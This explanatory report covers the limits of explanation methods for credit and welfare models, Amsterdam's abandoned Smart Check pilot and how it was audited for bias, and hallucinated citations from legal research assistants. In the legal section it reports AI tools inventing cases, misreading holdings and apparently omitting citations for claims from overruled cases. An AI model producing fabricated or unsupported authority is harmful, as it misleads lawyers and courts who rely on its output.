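The proofs for the middle column use a similar idea. A sufficiently flexible model can match any predictions for a finite list of other people and still be adjusted in small regions until it produces the required explanation. Collecting more explanations does not help, because the argument works for any finite number of them.

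Surprisingly, the result for SHAP holds even for additive models, where SHAP's attributions are exact, because one value from a curve does not determine the rest of it. If the curve can jump by any amount, a patient who learns how much being 86 raised their risk still cannot infer the effect of being 85. The doctors who reviewed the pneumonia model did not have this problem because they could see the whole age curve.

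These results concern certainty and assume very little about the model. A recipient may still be able to guess well. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for exploring data and finding bugs, and they leave open whether many explanations could support highly probable conclusions. They also treat informativeness as a minimum requirement, since an explanation could meet the definition and still rule out almost nothing useful.

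Still, the results suggest that a lender that wants applicants to rely on explanations of individual decisions should restrict its model and tell them about the restriction. Limiting the model to a shallow tree would work, but a person can read a shallow tree directly, so there is little need for SHAP. A limit on the slope is more interesting because it could make counterfactuals informative for a neural network that nobody can read. A large boosted model has neither advantage. The 1,650 trees in Pratama and Tseng's system have limited depth, but rewriting them as one tree could take thousands of levels. The proof for trees with at most K levels uses samples of more than 2^K cases, so the guarantee would have no practical value.

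### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards that would inform applicants of these limits. In their paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in a current account, and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. The applicant might save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. This plan assumes that the advice will still hold when the applicant is two years older, and that a balance above $14,000 would be at least as good. With a complex model, either assumption could be false.

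The sample card explains a refusal by a decision tree trained on German credit records. It advises the applicant, who has no savings, to open a savings account and put 100 Deutsche Marks in it. It then states how far the advice holds:

- A larger amount would also be enough, provided the applicant does not open a checking account.
- Housing and other loans make no difference.
- A change in other facts, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, might lead to another refusal.
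- Similar applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and savings below 100 Deutsche Marks would get the same refusal and the same advice.

The condition about the checking account is odd, and a plain counterfactual would have left it out. But this card describes a decision tree, and the bank could have shown the applicant the tree itself. For a large ensemble, the region in which the advice holds might be so small that the card would be useful mainly as a warning not to rely on the advice. That would still be better than letting the applicant save for two years because of unreliable advice.

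A card like this mainly helps an applicant who accepts the refusal and wants a different result next time, but CK thought the credit check was wrong.

### Evidence that a decision was wrong

Researchers distinguish contesting a decision, which aims to reverse it, from seeking recourse, which aims to get a different outcome next time. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving people enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. They also distinguish contestability and recourse from justifying the use of a model as a whole. Developers and decision-makers justify a model by showing that it is reliable, whereas a person who contests a decision has to find the error.

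Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the usual explanations do not help people much in contesting decisions. They first define what it means for a decision to be wrong by the lender's own standards. In the strongest sense, a refusal is wrong if the applicant would have repaid, but nobody can observe this when the lender decides. In a weaker sense, it is wrong if people with the applicant's true characteristics repay often enough to pass the lender's cut-off. For example, if the cut-off is 80% and 90% of such people repay, but the model estimates 75%, the refusal is wrong in the weaker sense even if this applicant would have defaulted.

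An explanation can look suspicious without showing an error of either kind. Suppose a counterfactual shows that €50 more in annual income would have secured the loan. Two people this similar should presumably get the same decision, so the lender seems to have misjudged one of them, but the mistake might have been to approve the richer one. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict shows only that there is an error somewhere near the applicant. Even this assumes that similar people should be treated alike, which is not always true. For example, a lender has good reason to distinguish between applicants aged 17 and 18.

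LIME has the same problem. If LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances, the model's probabilities are probably wrong for some nearby cases, though the errors may be too small to change any decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision.

The first is disagreement among equally good models. A lender could train 100 models on the same data, varying only choices such as the random starting point. Suppose 70 refuse the applicant and 30 approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model drawn at random has at least a 30% chance of misjudging this applicant. This lower bound can never exceed 50%, so it cannot show by itself that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. It seems more useful for obtaining a human review than for overturning the decision.

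The second is incorrect data. If the applicant can prove that the recorded facts are wrong, and the model would have approved the application with the correct ones, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. The loan applicant whose opening date was recorded wrongly has this kind of evidence.

The third is relevant evidence that the model did not use. vzbv reports that one consumer told a German advice centre he had more than €300,000 available and no debts, yet his new SCHUFA score was only 695. If the score does not include savings, a lender could accept that it is accurate for what it measures and still consider him a safe borrower. Freiesleben and colleagues show that, with ideal models, extra evidence never increases the expected number of errors. In practice, a lender may have no model that includes the new evidence, so somebody has to negotiate with the applicant.

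To find errors in their data, people need to see what the lender recorded and test what would happen with different values. Huang and Grote consider ordinary counterfactuals an inefficient way to find these errors, because a program chooses which changes to report. They suggest letting people try their own changes on the model a limited number of times. Freiesleben and colleagues make a similar proposal, and both proposals resemble Stewart's right to rerun a system. The loan applicant could enter the correct opening date and see the score drop from 9 to 3. Limiting the number of attempts would make a secret formula harder to reconstruct.

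It is less clear that the GDPR already gives people this access. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that it does, because the right to give one's own view should let people submit extra evidence, and the right to an explanation could include testing the model. They admit that this could be expensive and expose company secrets. They also argue that standard explanation methods do not satisfy the right to contest. The CJEU, however, was willing to let the Vienna court accept an account of how different data would have changed the result.

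The two positions are closer than they look. The CJEU treated the right to check one's personal data as separate from the right to an explanation, and CK has both. If she found that her data contained the wrong address, and the company told her that a different address would have changed the result, she would have strong grounds to contest the refusal. If the company chose to tell her only about some other change, she would not know whether the wrong address mattered.

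### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right to an explanation. An organisation that uses certain high-risk AI systems to make decisions must give the people affected a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Credit scoring is on the high-risk list. The Act's duties for such systems were due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment has postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the amendment may not have delayed this right.

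*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) scores ten post-hoc methods against the Act, rating each from 1 to 5 on seven properties. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers changed every one after checking the literature. A legal expert decided which properties each article requires. For Article 86, these are faithfulness, stability, brevity and, in part, resistance to manipulation.

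SHAP scores highest for Article 86, at 0.80 out of 1. This is the average of its scores for faithfulness (1.0), robustness (0.8) and brevity (0.6). Robustness combines stability and resistance to manipulation. Anchors scores 0.68, and RuleSHAP, which turns SHAP results into rules, scores 0.67. Applying the same formula to the published ratings gives 0.67 for DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals, and 0.40 for LIME.

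SHAP's lead depends on its perfect ratings for faithfulness. Sovrano and colleagues gave it 5 out of 5 both for naming only inputs that matter and for missing none. But SHAP failed on both counts in the small models that Létoffé and colleagues built. If both ratings were 3 instead of 5, SHAP's overall score would fall to 0.67 and anchors would rank first. Sovrano and colleagues tested how sensitive the ranking is to the legal weights, but not to the ratings.

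Sovrano and colleagues describe the scores as a guide to promising methods, not as proof of compliance. The study can help a lender choose an explanation method for an opaque model it already has. But it excludes readable models that make the decision themselves, so it cannot show whether a points table would meet Article 86 better.

### SCHUFA's new score

SCHUFA has since replaced its basic score with one whose criteria consumers can see and whose result they can calculate themselves, as Fiedler (2026) reports in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*. According to vzbv, the agency holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population of Germany. BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score* gives 17 March 2026 as the start date. Biallo (2026) describes a points system with twelve criteria, similar in form to the points tables for criminal risk. SCHUFA told Biallo that it does not use age, origin, sex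 or name.

This gives consumers much of what the Vienna expert wanted for CK. A person who knows the criteria and the points can check the sum, see which answers lost them the most points and work out how a correction would change the result. None of this requires a reference group, a distance measure or a separate explanation method.

Consumers still complained. vzbv analysed cases they brought to German advice centres between March and May 2026. The centres recorded these cases because they were unusual, so the sample does not show how common the problems are. Several people reported that their rating had fallen when the system changed, although their finances had not worsened. Some asked SCHUFA to explain the drop and received only general information. The published formula explains only the new score, so it cannot explain a change from the old one, whose formula was secret.

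Other people understood the criteria but disagreed with them. One objected to losing points for switching providers to save money. A 22-year-old complained that the score treated normal features of being young as risks. SCHUFA may not use age directly, but another consumer pointed out that a criterion based on the age of someone's oldest credit card disadvantages young people. Complaints like these are easier to make when the criteria are public. But they challenge the design of the score and would not show that SCHUFA had misapplied it to anyone.

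Correcting the data can also be difficult. One consumer wanted SCHUFA to change its record of how long he had lived at his address. The agency would do so only if he paid for an official certificate and submitted it, and it did not tell him where the original date had come from.

Germany has also passed a law on scoring, section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act, which applies from November 2026 and sets more detailed requirements for transparency and the use of data. vzbv welcomes it but asks how consumers will find out how a score affected whether they got a loan or a phone contract. They could not learn this just by calculating the score, because the phone company decides what score is high enough.

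## Welfare fraud checks in Amsterdam: an interpretable model that was dropped

A credit agency owes an explanation mainly to the people it scores. A city that scores welfare applicants also owes one to the elected councillors who are accountable for the system and to outsiders who want to check the city's claims.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and the government resigned over it in 2021. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation for SyRI, a state system for detecting fraud, partly because the legislation gave no information about how the risk model worked (Çapkurt, 2025, *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*).

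Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, an interpretable model for screening welfare applications. The city published the model's purpose and data, tested it for bias and gave journalists the code. It dropped the model after a pilot in 2023. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

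### Fifteen facts about an applicant

A caseworker in Amsterdam screens each welfare application and can send suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, told the journalists that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening so that investigators would look into fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

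The model was an explainable boosting machine, the kind of additive model described earlier for pneumonia patients. It used 15 features to score each application and flagged any that scored above 0.56. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists addresses, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits as the data used. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It also avoided postal codes, because they can stand in for ethnicity.

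The city wanted a model that would show which data had led to a flag. An employee checked each flagged application against six questions, including whether the three most important data points clearly indicated a problem. The application could go to an investigator only after this check, and another employee made the final decision.

Applicants may not have received the same information. The application form told them about the algorithm and let them opt out, which nobody did. But Çapkurt could not tell from the published documents whether the city told flagged applicants why the model had picked them. The highest Dutch court for welfare cases requires authorities to be able to explain why they checked someone. With an additive model, the city could have explained a check by listing the largest terms in the applicant's score.

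The right to an explanation that CK relied on in Austria would probably not have helped in Amsterdam. It covers solely automated decisions, and Çapkurt, vice-chair of the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission, thinks the employees had too much discretion for their decisions to count as solely automated. The commission was one of the bodies that approved the project.

### Bias before and after reweighting

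The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these rates for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
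| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants, although nationality was not an input, and the last is worse for Dutch applicants. City officials chose the second measure because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which is unusual, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

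No adjustment could have made all four measures equal. The rates in the table imply that investigators considered about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data worth investigating. Suppose a new model flagged 40 of every 100 applicants in each group, including 20% of those not worth investigating. It would wrongly flag 8 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants and 10.6 of every 100 Dutch applicants, so 20% of the flags would be wrong for non-Dutch applicants and 26.5% for Dutch applicants.

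The city reduced the bias by reweighting the training data. It gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals among past cases that had merited investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. The model therefore learned a weaker link between a migration background and a suspicious application.

After reweighting, the two groups had almost the same share of wrongly flagged applicants. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests. But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the last measure grew substantially. So did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The model was already more likely to flag full-time parents wrongly, and the city had not tested for bias against parents.

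### The pilot on live applications

Between April and August 2023, the model scored 1,582 new applications and flagged 408 of them, or 26%. Caseworkers had previously flagged about 7% of the beneficiary population.

Accounts of the model's performance conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations, and that the chance of finding a real problem barely changed. The city reported on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives. According to Lighthouse, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications, but the joint news story describes a person reviewing each application as well. It is hard to say who is right without the underlying records, but the model flagged a quarter of applications and so did not meet the aim of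 flagging fewer people.

The bias also changed direction. The reweighted model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse treats this as new bias, while the city called its own bias analysis inconclusive.

The pilot's small size may explain part of this disagreement. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% difference would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large by chance about one time in six. The pilot was therefore probably too small to show whether the model treated women unfairly.

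Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. City councillors endorsed his decision in April 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Çapkurt objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, so the question is how much is acceptable. This is a fair criticism of the alderman's standard, which the caseworkers would also have failed. But the city had not decided before the pilot how large a difference it would tolerate, and after two tests with opposite results it had little evidence that another adjustment would last.

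### What outsiders could check, in Amsterdam and Rotterdam

When Lighthouse asked for the code and documents in early 2023, Amsterdam complied immediately. The journalists received several versions of the model and could build a hypothetical applicant to see how each feature affected the score. They confirmed the city's finding that the first version was biased against migrants and men.

Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals. The totals covered eight demographic splits, such as citizenship and parenthood, for three sets of data, before and after reweighting.

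This arrangement required trust, because the city could have sent false numbers. Lighthouse saw no sign of that, but the city could not reproduce its own split between training and test cases. Some results for the reweighted model also differed from the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the conclusions were much the same. A readable model does not make an audit reproducible if the owner has not kept exact records of the data.

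The bias findings also depended more on access than on readability. The journalists counted wrong flags in each group, which they could have done with any model if somebody ran it on the same records. Reading the 15 curves would not have shown that the model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants, because that rate also depends on how the features are distributed among those applicants.

The same journalists had already found bias in an opaque model in Rotterdam. The consultancy Accenture built that model, which passed 315 inputs through 500 decision trees. The inputs included people's mental health history and hobbies, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*. From 2018 the city used the model's scores to put thousands of recipients under investigation, and hundreds lost their benefits. The journalists reconstructed and tested the system and found that it discriminated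 by ethnicity and gender. The city eventually suspended it.

Getting access was much harder there. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries, and of dozens of cities, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. Even then, *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) reports that officials sent some of the key information by accident. Rotterdam also told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. It could have run this test even on an opaque model, so the failure to test was more a management problem than a technical one.

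Amsterdam's model was still easier to scrutinize than Rotterdam's. An auditor could see exactly how much each feature added to a score, which for Rotterdam's trees would have required a post-hoc method such as SHAP. A committee of welfare recipients in Amsterdam also discussed individual variables and got some removed, whereas Rotterdam residents could not realistically have debated 315 inputs.

### Biased labels and a different population

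Nobody could tell from this access whether the training labels were right. The labels recorded what investigators had concluded, and the city admitted that labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If investigators had judged migrants more harshly, the model would have learned the same bias. Suppose its curve showed a higher risk for people with many past addresses. The curve would look the same whether these people made more mistakes in their applications or investigators scrutinised them more closely.

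The bias tests have the same weakness. A flag counted as wrong only if city staff decided the application did not merit investigation, so any prejudice they shared with earlier investigators would make some wrong flags look correct. Doctors could correct the asthma term in the pneumonia model because they knew from medicine that asthma is dangerous. Welfare officials have no comparable knowledge of how much risk an extra address should add.

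The live applicants also differed from the people in the training data. Caseworkers had already picked out the training cases as suspicious, so investigators had labelled more than half of them worth investigating. If 7% of live applications merited investigation, and the two populations were otherwise alike, an application that scored 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of meriting investigation.

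Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off was too low for live use and that the city could easily have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The reweighting had balanced the errors for one set of past applications, but this did not guarantee balance for new ones. An expert who had read every curve in the model might still not have predicted the change.

### Whether the city should score applicants at all

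The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, first heard about Smart Check in late 2021. Its feedback led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. In March 2022 it nevertheless advised the city to stop. It argued that:

- variables such as year of birth were discriminatory
- processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent
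- the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

Removing age answered only part of the first objection. The second would apply even to a perfectly fair and accurate model, because the city would still have to profile everyone to find a small minority. The third was also partly justified, because city councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of development. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing them rather than asking for a vote.

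Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing errors between two broad groups could leave the model unfair to smaller ones, such as migrant women. In November 2023 he recommended ending the project because the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

Officials defended the model by arguing that the alternative was also intrusive. Until 2007, the city visited every applicant at home. Caseworkers then screened applicants instead, which led to needless investigations of many people, and Bodaar wanted to check only those who really needed it. The model's output was only advice, and employees made every decision. De Koning thought the Participation Council would never have supported the project, because its members feared another scandal.

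Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that stopping it returned the city to a process with its own measured bias. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agrees that the old process discriminates and says the council had always said so. Berkers's argument is strong against anyone who rejected Smart Check only because it was biased, but weaker against the council, which also objected to the profiling itself, an objection that comparing error rates cannot settle.

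In January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council, citing an evaluation that found the system was not working properly. The city said it would consult organisations representing recipients until it had a replacement (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Amsterdam also promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

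## Legal research assistants: answers with cited authority

Amsterdam's officials had no independent way to check whether investigators had labelled past cases correctly. Lawyers who use a language model for research are in a better position, because courts publish their decisions. When a model answers a question of law, the lawyer needs authority for the answer, meaning a statute or court decision that supports it. The lawyer can read that authority before relying on the answer.

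### The duty to check

In Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, the American Bar Association's ethics committee warned that relying on these tools' output without an appropriate degree of independent verification "could violate the duty to provide competent representation" (quoted by Vaquill, a legal software vendor).

Some courts now want more specific rules. A recent change to one state's court rules, described in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), requires filings to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, reports that the State Bar of California has proposed a similar duty for lawyers. Under a Texas proposal, anyone who signs a filing would vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. (A holding is what the court decided on the legal point before it.)

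In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known breach, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court cases involving AI-fabricated material. It held 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026).

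Not all of these cases involve invented citations. Of the 2,203 matters in the database when Demir consulted it, 933 involved a real authority cited for something it does not support.

The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, and Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. Some of the fall may be due to delays in finding cases. The database now has about 944 cases from before 2026, a third more than it had at the end of 2025, so the latest quarters will probably grow too. The count can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. Charlotin thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered.

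### From a question to a cited answer

Language models are poor at recalling citations. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on supplying case citations without access to documents, and the strongest scored below 7 out of 100. Legal research tools therefore use grounding, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation.

Suppose a lawyer asks whether police in California may search a car without a warrant because the driver cannot produce a licence. In *Arturo D.*, a court upheld such a search. The later case *People v. Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.*, so the driver's failure to produce a licence is no longer enough by itself. Vendors publish few details of their systems, but a typical one works like this:

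1. **Splitting.** A program cuts every court decision into passages, perhaps a few paragraphs long, and stores each with its case name, court and date.
2. **Turning passages into vectors.** A neural network converts each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. **Searching.** The same network converts the lawyer's question into a vector q. The program looks for passages whose vectors p point in nearly the same direction, often by calculating (q · p) / (|q| |p|). A result of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means that the two have nothing in common.
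4. **Ranking.** A slower model may compare the best few dozen passages with the question and reorder them. Filters can remove decisions from other states or decisions that later courts have overruled.
5. **Building the prompt.** The program puts the top passages into the language model's input, along with the question and an instruction to answer from them.
6. **Generating.** The model writes an answer and attaches citations to its statements.
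7. **Checking.** Another program, or the lawyer, compares each statement with the passage cited for it.

The search in step 3 measures similarity of meaning, not legal authority. In a simplified example, each vector has only two numbers, one for how much a passage concerns roadside searches and one for how much it concerns overruling earlier cases. The lawyer's question is (1, 0). A passage from *Arturo D.* at (0.9, 0.1) has a similarity of 0.99 to the question. The passage in which *Lopez* overrules that case, at (0.6, 0.7), has a similarity of 0.65, so the search would put the abandoned rule first.

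### Four ways to get the car search wrong

| Error | Step | What the lawyer might read |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong passage retrieved | Searching | A rule about searching cars after an arrest, which does not answer the question |
| Overruled case used | Ranking | Police may search for identification, citing *Arturo D.* |
| Holding misread | Generating | Police may search for identification, citing *Lopez* |
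| Citation attached to the wrong claim | Generating | A missing licence is not enough to justify a search, citing *Arturo D.* |

All four answers cite real cases, so looking up the citation to see whether the case exists would catch none of them.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports that a commercial tool, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, got this point of law wrong by describing *Arturo D.* as good law and citing *Lopez* in support. A likely explanation is that a court has to describe a rule to overrule it, so a passage of *Lopez* can look like support for the old rule. Filtering out overruled cases would not have helped, because *Lopez* itself is good law.

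Filters can also hide the evidence of a mistake. In several answers, Westlaw's tool repeated a proposition from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the text and leaves out any case that Westlaw has flagged as overruled. If so, the lawyer gets no citation for the claims most likely to be false.

Other errors came from misreading a decision. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, the court described the defendant's announcement that it would recognise users' intellectual property in a virtual world. Westlaw's tool reported that the court had recognised those rights. A lawyer could find this mistake only by reading the passage closely enough to see that the court was describing the defendant's position.

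A model also needs to recognise when no retrieved passage answers the question. Demir tested this with 5,314 excerpts from court opinions, each with several possible holdings for a cited case and the option "none of these". In 1,670 of them, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was the right answer. Six language models chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. They were mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest models might do better. Jev, a specialised model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, chose a wrong holding in 30% of them, but it rejected the correct holding in 26% of the items that contained one.

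Automatic checking has a similar trade-off. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked models to find them. GPT-5 with search tools found 84% of the bad citations, including 83% of those where the case did not support the claim, but only 53% of wrong page references. Its F1 score of 55%, which combines completeness and precision, implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. That share would probably be higher in ordinary filings, where bad citations are less common than in the test, which had about one in four.

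Even a passage that supports the sentence may be the wrong authority. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should ask whether an authority justifies the claim for the relevant court, place and date. A Nevada decision might match a sentence about car searches word for word, but it would not settle a question of California law.

### The Stanford study of 2024

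The main vendors made strong claims for grounded tools before anyone had tested them independently. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content.

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested three commercial products with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly in advance so that they could not select the ones that produced errors:

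- 80 general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation
- 70 questions about differences between jurisdictions, overturned cases or new developments
- 22 questions with a false premise, for example that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels
- 30 questions of simple fact, such as who wrote an opinion.

Legal experts scored each answer by hand. They called an answer hallucinated if it contained a false statement or if a cited source did not support a key claim. For example, an answer that said the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, would count as a hallucination even though the statement is true. An accurate answer had to be correct and properly cited. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

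| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working without documents, so grounding probably helped. Practical Law's hallucination rate is about as low as Lexis's only because it so often gave incomplete answers. Excluding incomplete answers, about 45% of Practical Law's answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis.

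Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis, which gave them more chances to include a false statement. If errors were equally likely in every stretch of text, the extra length alone would raise a 17% rate to about 26%. That would explain roughly half the gap between the two products.

The vendors disputed how to test the tools and what counts as a hallucination. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, then granted access after the researchers published their first results. LawSites (2024) reported that Westlaw "did not fare well" in the updated study. LexisNexis released a new version and said it did not promise perfection, only that its linked citations were free of hallucinations. That promise seems to mean that each link leads to a real document, a test that the answer about *Lopez* would pass.

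### Newer tests

These results apply to older products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study did not cover Lexis's Protégé or Westlaw's CoCounsel, both released in 2025. Later independent tests have not covered them either.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested three smaller legal products and ChatGPT in July 2025 on 200 questions, mostly supplied by large law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy was between 78% and 81% for the legal products and 80% for ChatGPT. The legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their cited sources. On an overall score that combined accuracy, sources and presentation, the four products scored 74% to 78%, and lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%.

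Vendors chose whether to take part in the Vals AI benchmark and could withdraw before publication, which may have made the results look better. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were absent. Thomson Reuters now has its own benchmark, CoCoBench, and Thomson Reuters (2026) argues that yes-or-no grading can hide failures that an experienced attorney would notice. That may be true, but a vendor's test of its own product is weak evidence of the product's error rate.

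*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding recent test. Practising lawyers wrote 413 research questions and listed what a correct answer to each must contain, about nine items on average. The test covered thirteen models released between February and June 2026, which could search the web and a case law database. An answer passed only if it contained every item and its sources checked out. A language model graded the answers. In a trial, it agreed with the majority of a panel of attorneys on 87% of the answers, about as often as individual attorneys did.

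The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave passing answers to 42.9% of the questions with search tools and only 8.7% without them, which is strong evidence that retrieval helps. The pass rate is low partly because the standard is strict. If an answer needs nine items and the model has a 91% chance of getting each one right, it will get all nine only 43% of the time. Still, the omissions were often serious. Across all the models, answers to 29.5% of questions missed at least one of the most important items. Another 4.3% of answers contained everything required but failed because a cited link was invalid or did not lead to the authority claimed.

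Models did worst on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, as a lawyer must with *Arturo D.* and *Lopez*. Their pass rate was 20% on those questions and 30% on the rest.

Scores have improved since then. On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) leaderboard with 55.8%, while Claude Opus 4.8 had 43.8% on the same questions. The best model's failure rate fell from about 56% to 44% within a few months. Newer models are not always better, though, as GPT-6 Astra scored 39.4%, slightly below the older GPT-5.5.

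The drop in errors since the Stanford study is harder to measure. The 17% and 33% rates count false statements and unsupported citations, while Legal Research Bench also counts omissions as failures. The questions and products differ too. Commercial tools have probably improved, since the models behind them have, but none of these tests gives a current error rate for Westlaw or Lexis. Lawyers still get into trouble using these tools. Demir describes a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

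Results can be compared across model generations for invented citations alone. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models. The share of citations that were invented, or that paired a case name with another case's reference, fell from about 25% for early models to 1.2% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cite more cases, and more obscure ones, so each document takes longer to check.

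### Evidence for an answer, reasons for a decision

Cited authority suits legal research because the lawyer needs to know whether the answer is right, and it hardly matters why the model produced it. A model might remember from training that *Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.* and attach the citation afterwards. Wallat and colleagues would call that citation correct but unfaithful. The lawyer can still open *Lopez*, confirm the point and cite it to a judge, who will read the same decision. Tests of whether a model used its source matter more to the people who build the tool.

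The lawyer has to read the cited decision to check the answer. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case in which a lawyer admitted using AI to revise a brief without verifying its citations. After opposing counsel complained of invented quotations, the lawyer's corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

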